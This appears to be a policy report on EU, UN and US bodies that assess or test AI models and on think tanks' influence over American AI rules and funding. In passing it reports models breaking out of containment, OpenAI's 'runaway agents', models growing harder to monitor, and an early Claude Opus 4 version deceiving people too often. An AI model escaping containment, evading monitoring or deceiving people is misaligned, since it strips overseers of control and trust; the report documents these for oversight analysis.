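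A majority of the whole panel (31 votes) must approve an alert. The alert must include the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the company. The AI Office can ask the panel for more information. Once the alert is complete, the office has two weeks to decide whether to close it or use the Commission's powers, such as requesting information, evaluating the model or ordering the company to reduce the risk. If the office decides to act, it informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, before doing so.

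The Commission must consider an alert from the scientific panel but does not have to act on it. The AI Office must give the panel its reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. Nor does the regulation expressly require anyone to publish the alert. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator's staff must answer their advisory panel's recommendations in print. The EU pays panel members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members, who have other jobs, would not be paid for work on an alert that the panel raises on its own initiative.

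No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026, but the panel helped with the Commission's inquiry into the summer's hacking incidents. It held a special meeting with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen on 9 October and then contributed questions to the formal requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment, say whether it affected the EU and explain what they had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

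The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel spent the morning on the AI Office's first enforcement actions and the afternoon planning work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Nearly six months after its appointment, the panel was still deciding what its first projects should cover.

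The AI Office was already investigating these incidents, so an alert from the panel would have added little, and the lack of one doesn't show that the panel is timid. Alerts will matter more if the panel sees a danger that the Commission would prefer not to address, perhaps because doing so would start a trade dispute with the United States.

### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

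Two other bodies assess the scientific evidence on AI without testing models or recommending policies. The International AI Safety Report began at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries and international organisations. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two short updates came out in late 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

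The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and the panel's yearly report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The United States voted against the members' appointment, which the Assembly approved in February 2026.

Because neither body makes recommendations, a government that dislikes a policy has less reason to reject the science, and governments that disagree about regulation can still accept a common account of what models can do. The disadvantage is that the same evidence can support opposite decisions. For example, a legislator could argue for or against a bill by quoting the first International AI Safety Report's description of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose the wrong measures, while those that wait for proof may act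 too late.

Decisions that cite these bodies are hard to find, and the best example is indirect. California's working group on frontier AI cited the International AI Safety Report in 2025, and SB 53 then adopted some of the group's principles. The group drew on many other sources, so the law might have been much the same without the report. The report may also have had influence through its writers. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models while he was leading work on the report. He could carry its findings into the code without citing them, but he would probably have given similar advice if the report had never existed.

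Such a panel can also help legislators judge whether a developer can supervise itself. The UN panel's account of OpenAI's runaway agents, published in September, reported how long the company's engineers took to understand what was happening. But the panel can't compel a company to open its logs, so it depends on what companies and researchers choose to share. No well-known decision to restrict or delay a particular model has been based on either body's work.

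These bodies also share some experts. Bengio is on both the EU's panel and the UK institute's advisory board. When several of the bodies agree, legislators should not count each one as separate confirmation.

### Whether money and legal access would be enough

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $10 million a year | £66 million a year | Members paid for tasks the AI Office requests |
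| Staff | No permanent director | More than 100 technical staff | 60 experts, mostly with university jobs |
| Access to models | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Through the Commission, which can demand it |
| Publication | Reports stopped in 2026 | Research, but not a full list of models under test | Opinions, unless confidential |
| Power over a release | None | None | None, but it can alert the Commission |

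Many critics would give public testers more money and a legal right to examine models. The British institute's record supports more funding. With about eight times CAISSI's budget, it has tested dozens of models and, if the peer was right, found faults in two of the most capable ones before launch. The EU's record supports a legal right of access. When the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered fell short, the AI Office could demand more, while a British or American tester could only have asked again.

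Neither system shows what would happen with both. The EU's requests have so far mostly produced written answers, which someone has to check. Uuk describes an open letter in which several campaign groups and researchers complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing use and test results.

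Sceptics doubt that any public body could keep up with developers, who pay salaries that governments can't match and know a model's history because they built it. Developers also have far more computing power, which is useful for testing as well as training because an agent that fails a hacking task on a small budget may succeed with many more attempts. The British institute warned in July that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A criminal group or a foreign government could spend more on an attack than the institute spent testing whether it was possible.

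A law could reduce this gap even if the government still had less money than the companies. It could require a developer to provide the computing power for official tests or pay a fee to fund them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Testers also don't need to repeat all of a developer's work. They can read its results, rerun a sample and try attacks that it didn't. In some areas they may know more than the company, since an intelligence agency understands how real attackers work and a weapons laboratory knows which steps in building a weapon are hardest.

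Even with money and access, testers would still have trouble knowing where to look, as even OpenAI's own engineers did during the summer's break-ins. Money and access are therefore most useful for questions that a tester can define in advance, such as whether a model helps with a known kind of attack, and less useful for finding behaviour that nobody expected. A tester could ask for more time to look for unexpected behaviour, but it would need a regulator with the power to hold back the model's release.

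Even if Congress gave CAISI $80 million a year and a right to examine every frontier model, the White House could still remove its director and keep its results secret. Congress could give the director a fixed term, but the courts might let the president dismiss them anyway. A legal duty to publish results, except for details that would help an attacker, would be harder to evade.

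## How much think tanks influence AI policy, and whose influence it is

Think tanks have no right to examine AI models and no power over the people who build them. But they have influenced some American AI rules, especially the 2022 limits on chip exports to China, mostly through staff who moved into government. There is much less evidence that they change what AI companies train or release.

### How think tanks reach officials

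Some think tanks write the first draft of a policy. Officials who must produce an order quickly on a subject few of them know well may welcome text from someone who has studied it for years. A draft can also settle details that nobody revisits later, such as which models a rule covers.

Think tanks also lend and train staff. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and nonprofits, which usually keep paying their salaries. Fellowships similarly place people in congressional offices, where few staff have technical training.

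Testimony puts a proposal on the public record and lets legislators question its author. All three witnesses at a September 2023 U.S. Senate hearing on advanced technologies came from think tanks (*Senate Hearing 118-136*, 2023). There was one each from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), RAND, which does much of its research for the US government, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Legislators can also be involved in a think tank's work from the start. Senator Todd Young was an honorary co-chair of the commission behind the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026).

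The political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984 why timing matters, describing three largely separate streams: the problems that worry officials, the proposals that specialists are working on, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. Large changes mostly happen in short "policy windows", when a crisis or a new government makes officials want to act and somebody already has a suitable proposal. A think tank may therefore spend years on an idea that nobody wants before a window opens and gives it a great deal of influence for a few weeks.

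AI often opens such windows. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a familiar pattern in which a company announces a frighteningly powerful model and officials scramble to respond. In May 2026, after someone had gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos, the White House was preparing an order on testing new models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) suggested adding a system for reporting incidents, including those involving unreleased models.

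But companies can use a policy window too, and a ready proposal is less likely to be adopted when better-connected people oppose it. The draft order would reportedly have asked developers to share models up to 90 days before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Trump withdrew it on 21 May after Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied him not to sign, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that worries about Mythos had changed the administration's approach very little.

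### RAND and Biden's 2023 executive order

RAND very probably helped write parts of the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. That month RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that its analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

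Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security. A spokesperson for RAND described its work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz cited both accounts in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He added that the order "captures all six" recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress.

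That official was Jeff Alstott, who had testified six weeks before Biden signed the order. The table compares his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), with *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023).

| What Alstott proposed | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Large computing clusters report to the government, protect themselves and check who uses them for very large jobs | Owners report large clusters; cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models |
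| Developers protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft | Developers above the same threshold report how they protect their models |
| Independent assessors examine models before, during and after training, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report the results of their own tests |
| Companies and agencies get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing equivalent |
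| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, check their customers | A framework encourages sellers to check customers |
| Sellers screen orders above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers screening; federally funded researchers must use sellers that follow it |

Cruz was mostly right about which subjects the order covered but wrong about what it did on them. The order turned several of Alstott's requirements into reporting duties and left out the boldest, a power to hold back unsafe models. A president would probably have needed a new law to create that power.

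The shared threshold of 10²⁶ operations suggests that RAND had influence, because Alstott could easily have chosen another number. But he had worked in the White House before joining RAND, so he may have told the Senate what officials already planned, and his testimony can't show who had the idea first. Politico's report of written drafts is better evidence, though the drafts themselves would be better still.

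Even the reporting duties were controversial, because they relied on the Defense Production Act. At a hearing in March 2024, Representative Nancy Mace called that use of the law "quite frankly, illegal" (transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives). Attorneys general from 20 states had made a similar argument. One of her witnesses, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another nonprofit, also testified against the order. His statement, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024), shows that opponents of AI regulation use the same channels as its supporters.

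Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Three days later, in an order reproduced in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's.

Parts of Biden's order had never fully taken effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* explains that the Commerce Department had proposed rules on developers' reports and foreign cloud customers but finished neither. Guidance agencies had already published, such as a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, remained available. The AI Safety Institute survived because Commerce had created it under older powers. The pilot of a national AI research resource also continued, and a House draft bill would make the resource permanent, according to FedScoop.

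RAND's proposals on synthetic DNA lasted better than those on AI developers. In May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace Biden's screening framework, and his AI Action Plan that July called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen orders and customers. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also reappeared in California's SB 53 and in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* (2026) reported in May that the administration might take up other ideas it had criticised. Kingdon's account would predict this, since a proposal can remain in the policy stream until the politics change.

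### CSET and the chip export controls

CSET's influence is easier to trace because its staff published their proposals more than two years before the government acted. In April 2020, Khan and Flynn argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that China could not build or maintain advanced chip factories without machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and that the three countries should withhold those machines.

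In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) listed the machines, materials and software to control and recommended that governments normally refuse licences for the most advanced. He was more lenient on the chips themselves, wanting to stop sales for uses such as military AI and surveillance but "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses".

The controls that the Commerce Department announced on 7 October 2022 restricted chipmaking machines, as Khan had proposed. But they also stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, even to ordinary businesses, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The United States also acted alone at first, whereas Khan had wanted it to act with its allies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) notes that the controls needed matching commitments from Japan and the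 Netherlands to work. CSET's papers therefore explain the controls on machines much better than those on chips.

CSET's former staff may explain more. Matheny, its founding director, worked in the White House until June 2022. Saif Khan joined the National Security Council in April 2021 and worked there under Tarun Chhabra, another former CSET fellow. A WIRED article, *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, describes Chhabra and Matheny approaching Alan Estevez, the new head of export controls, over breakfast in 2022. Estevez recalled that the White House wanted to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did.

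Without these officials, the government would probably still have restricted some chipmaking machines, because the first Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch to block sales of the most advanced ones. It is less likely that Commerce would have chosen such broad controls by itself. But Khan's paper had advised against part of what the White House did, and people can change their minds in office. The case therefore shows that CSET supplied knowledgeable officials, but not that it controlled their decisions.

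Matheny brought in one of those officials, Ben Buchanan, on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, according to records that the Washington Examiner obtained under freedom-of-information law and described in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026). Buchanan directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, and Semafor has called him one of the "key architects" of the chip controls.

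Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it each month, which weakens the claim that a donor paid for a White House official. However, the donor had funded much of the organisation where Buchanan built his expertise. Buchanan said that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

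In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and it received more than 10,000 replies. Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student research paper from Georgetown, compares the final Plan, published that July, with submissions from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir.

The closest match between a company's requests and the Plan is on data centre permits. Meta asked for a nationwide permit for data centres and for faster approval under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, and both ideas appear in the Plan. Agreement this detailed is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, Biden had also ordered faster approval of data centres on federal land, so companies did not have to persuade either party of the general aim.

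Dinesh also credits Meta with the Plan's support for open-weight models, because no other company he studied made them a priority. This evidence is weaker, since Sacks and Vice President JD Vance had already spoken in favour of such models, and Meta may have been asking for something the White House wanted anyway.

Several companies asked for federal rules to override state AI laws. The Plan did much less, only directing agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. The Senate had just dropped a stronger measure, a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws.

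The companies had already won the argument they cared about most on export controls when the Plan called for stricter enforcement, which Dinesh treats as a loss for them. Google and OpenAI had mainly objected to Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The Commerce Department withdrew that rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, according to the National Institute for Public Policy.

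He argues that the similarities can't be coincidental because the law requires agencies to consider relevant comments. That duty applies to binding regulations but not to plans like this one, and an official can read a comment without being persuaded by it.

His study leaves out think tanks, but the Plan includes some ideas that they had developed earlier, such as screening synthetic DNA and checking where advanced chips are to catch smugglers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had published a method for checking chip locations in 2024, and the Plan told officials to explore it. But Senator Tom Cotton had also proposed a law on the subject in May 2025, so the White House may have taken the idea from his bill.

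Staff probably shaped the Plan more than submissions did. Dean Ball, one of the Plan's main authors, joined the White House in April 2025 from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He left soon after publication for another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. As with the chip controls, when officials needed a text, they had a colleague who had spent years writing about AI policy outside government.

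### The Council on Foreign Relations and the Super Intelligence Force

The Council on Foreign Relations is trying to influence the Force that follows up the Accord. Three days after Trump announced the Force, the Council published Vinh Nguyen's advice. He recommended a wider membership for any industry-run regulator, a procedure for notifying the government of serious AI incidents, and a forum where allies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could comment on safety standards.

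Eight days later the Force ordered a system for companies to report breaches early, but Nguyen can't take credit for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation had suggested incident reporting in May, California already required it, and the summer's hacking incidents had made the need obvious. According to Fortune, Trump had also said when he announced the Force that it would consult public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure, so Nguyen can't take credit for that either.

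On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-run standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. Nine days later *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, set out how to design one. If the Force adopts this model, the Council may have improved an idea that came from one of the companies the body would regulate.

Nguyen thinks self-regulation can work under the right conditions, but not all experts at the Council on Foreign Relations agree. The Council's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless*, published on 1 October, argues that the Accord won't slow anyone down until the losses from safety failures exceed the gains from racing ahead. Officials can therefore find support for more than one policy in a single think tank's work.

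The Force is due to finish its work in February 2027. If it adopts one of Nguyen's more unusual proposals, such as asking a national laboratory to help choose what to measure or giving hospitals and banks a formal role in setting standards, it will be more likely that his article influenced it. The minutes of its meetings would be better evidence, but the Force may never publish them.

### Who pays for the work

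Much of the money for research on the risks of advanced AI has come from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It gets most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding, according to the Washington Examiner.

RAND has received less: six gifts totalling $41 million, according to records from Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, including Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). All of the money was for Matheny to spend at his discretion, and it supports work including biosecurity research, policy training and a centre on technology and security. RAND's revenue is more than $350 million a year, mostly from government, so it could survive without these gifts, but its work on AI policy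 would probably be much smaller.

The same donors support the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in government. Open Philanthropy provided its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. It has also placed fellows at the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House and think tanks including RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

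Some fellows have worked on policies that their funders care about. Horizon's profiles describe one who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who researched them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks had a fellow in his office before he introduced a 2025 bill that would have given American customers priority for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence act.

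Other donors have different aims. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid some staff in Biden's science office. The Daily Herald reported that a group led by Jacob Helberg, with money from Peter Thiel's venture firm, helped draft the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. Charles Koch, an industrialist who opposes most regulation, has long funded the Mercatus Center. Brookings, CSIS and CNAS all list large technology companies among their donors.

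Companies also lobby directly. Eight of them spent about $301 million on federal lobbying between 2020 and August 2025, according to Dinesh's analysis of figures from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics.

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2020 to August 2025 | AI-related bills among those it lobbied on in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $90.9 million | 11 of 43 |
| Amazon | $84.5 million | 7 of 108 |
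| Google | $58.2 million | 22 of 103 |
| Microsoft | $44.2 million | 30 of 126 |
| Palantir | $17.3 million | 0 of 7 |
| OpenAI | $2.6 million | 9 of 9 |
| Nvidia | $2.2 million | 1 of 1 |
| Anthropic | $1.4 million | 4 of 4 |

The lobbying totals cover every subject, including taxes and defence contracts. In 2024, only about a fifth of the bills the companies lobbied on had AI or a closely related term in the title. CSET received more from Open Philanthropy in three years than Meta spent on lobbying in more than five, so companies don't always spend far more than philanthropists. But the lobbying totals leave out campaign spending. In August 2025, for example, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund with more than $100 million.

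### Whether the funding amounts to capture

Cruz argues that AI companies used Open Philanthropy's network to influence the Biden administration "from the inside" and to hold back competitors. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. When RAND was advising on Biden's order, Matheny was one of the trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says it is "a conflict of interest" for Horizon's fellows to work on policies in which their funders have a stake.

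In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon reported that other critics feared the network's interest in long-term threats to human survival would distract Congress from present harms, and so from rules that would restrict AI companies now. Unlike Cruz, who thinks the network wants too much regulation, these critics think it wants the wrong kind. Both complaints could apply to a law that covered only catastrophic risks and that the leading companies could easily afford to comply with.

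The usual reply is that government needs these people. Matheny told senators in March 2023 that judging AI requires expertise "concentrated in the private sector" (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny, 2023). Without experts borrowed from think tanks, agencies would have to rely more on the companies, which have a more direct interest in the result. Horizon says it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs, and leaves host offices to direct the fellows' work. Some of its fellows have published essays against heavy regulation.

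Three facts weaken the simplest version of the charge. Khan and Flynn proposed limits on chipmaking machines in April 2020, before Anthropic existed, so they can't have written their paper to help it. Alstott's proposal to hold back unsafe models would have restricted Anthropic and OpenAI more than anyone. Matheny left Anthropic's trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's work, nine months before Cruz's letter described him as a member.

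RAND has also published results that don't suit a funder worried about AI, which is some evidence that Open Philanthropy doesn't dictate its findings. Alstott told the Senate in September 2023 that existing models could help people carry out biological attacks. But four months later, RAND published an experiment that found no significant difference between attack plans from teams that had used a language model and plans from teams that had used only the internet.

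A donor can have influence without dictating findings, by choosing researchers who already share its concerns and paying for enough of them to fill the available jobs. Officials will then hear some views more often than others, even if everyone involved says only what they believe. The evidence for this kind of influence is much stronger than the evidence that anyone paid for a particular conclusion.

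In 2025 Moskovitz tried to reduce his conflict of interest over Anthropic by transferring his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. He no longer profits personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, so its grants to organisations that advise on regulating the company still deserve scrutiny.

It would help if agencies published outside drafts along with the final rule, so that critics could see which provisions a donor's grantees had written and whether officials had changed them. RAND says that it requires staff to disclose conflicts of interest and that it names the funders of its published research, but these policies don't reveal what its staff wrote for the White House in private. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally doesn't cover such work either, because it applies to groups that the government sets up or uses as advisory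 panels, not to a single organisation that sends in a draft.

### Influence on what companies train and release

An organization that can persuade officials to write a rule may not be able to persuade a company to stop a training run. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

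Technical nonprofits have had more success when companies asked for their help. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first policy tying required safeguards to a model's abilities, and thanked ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, for its contribution. Under a later version of that policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. An idea that outsiders helped develop therefore affected how Anthropic released the model, but did not stop the release.

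Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, came closer to affecting the release itself. It examined an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it deceived people too often, and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic published the advice, said it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. Anthropic's own staff might have found and fixed the problem without Apollo. The company had also given Apollo access before release, which most think tanks never get.

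RAND has had some influence on AI security. In 2024 it published five levels of protection for model weights, ranging from defences against amateurs to those against the most capable governments. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to these levels. Anthropic recently delayed training, partly to protect its weights, but no public evidence connects that decision to RAND's work.

The chip controls have affected training more than any of these efforts, but the effect has been in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. CSET's former staff had helped to limit what he could train without having to persuade him, because the Commerce Department could refuse a licence to the companies that sold the chips.
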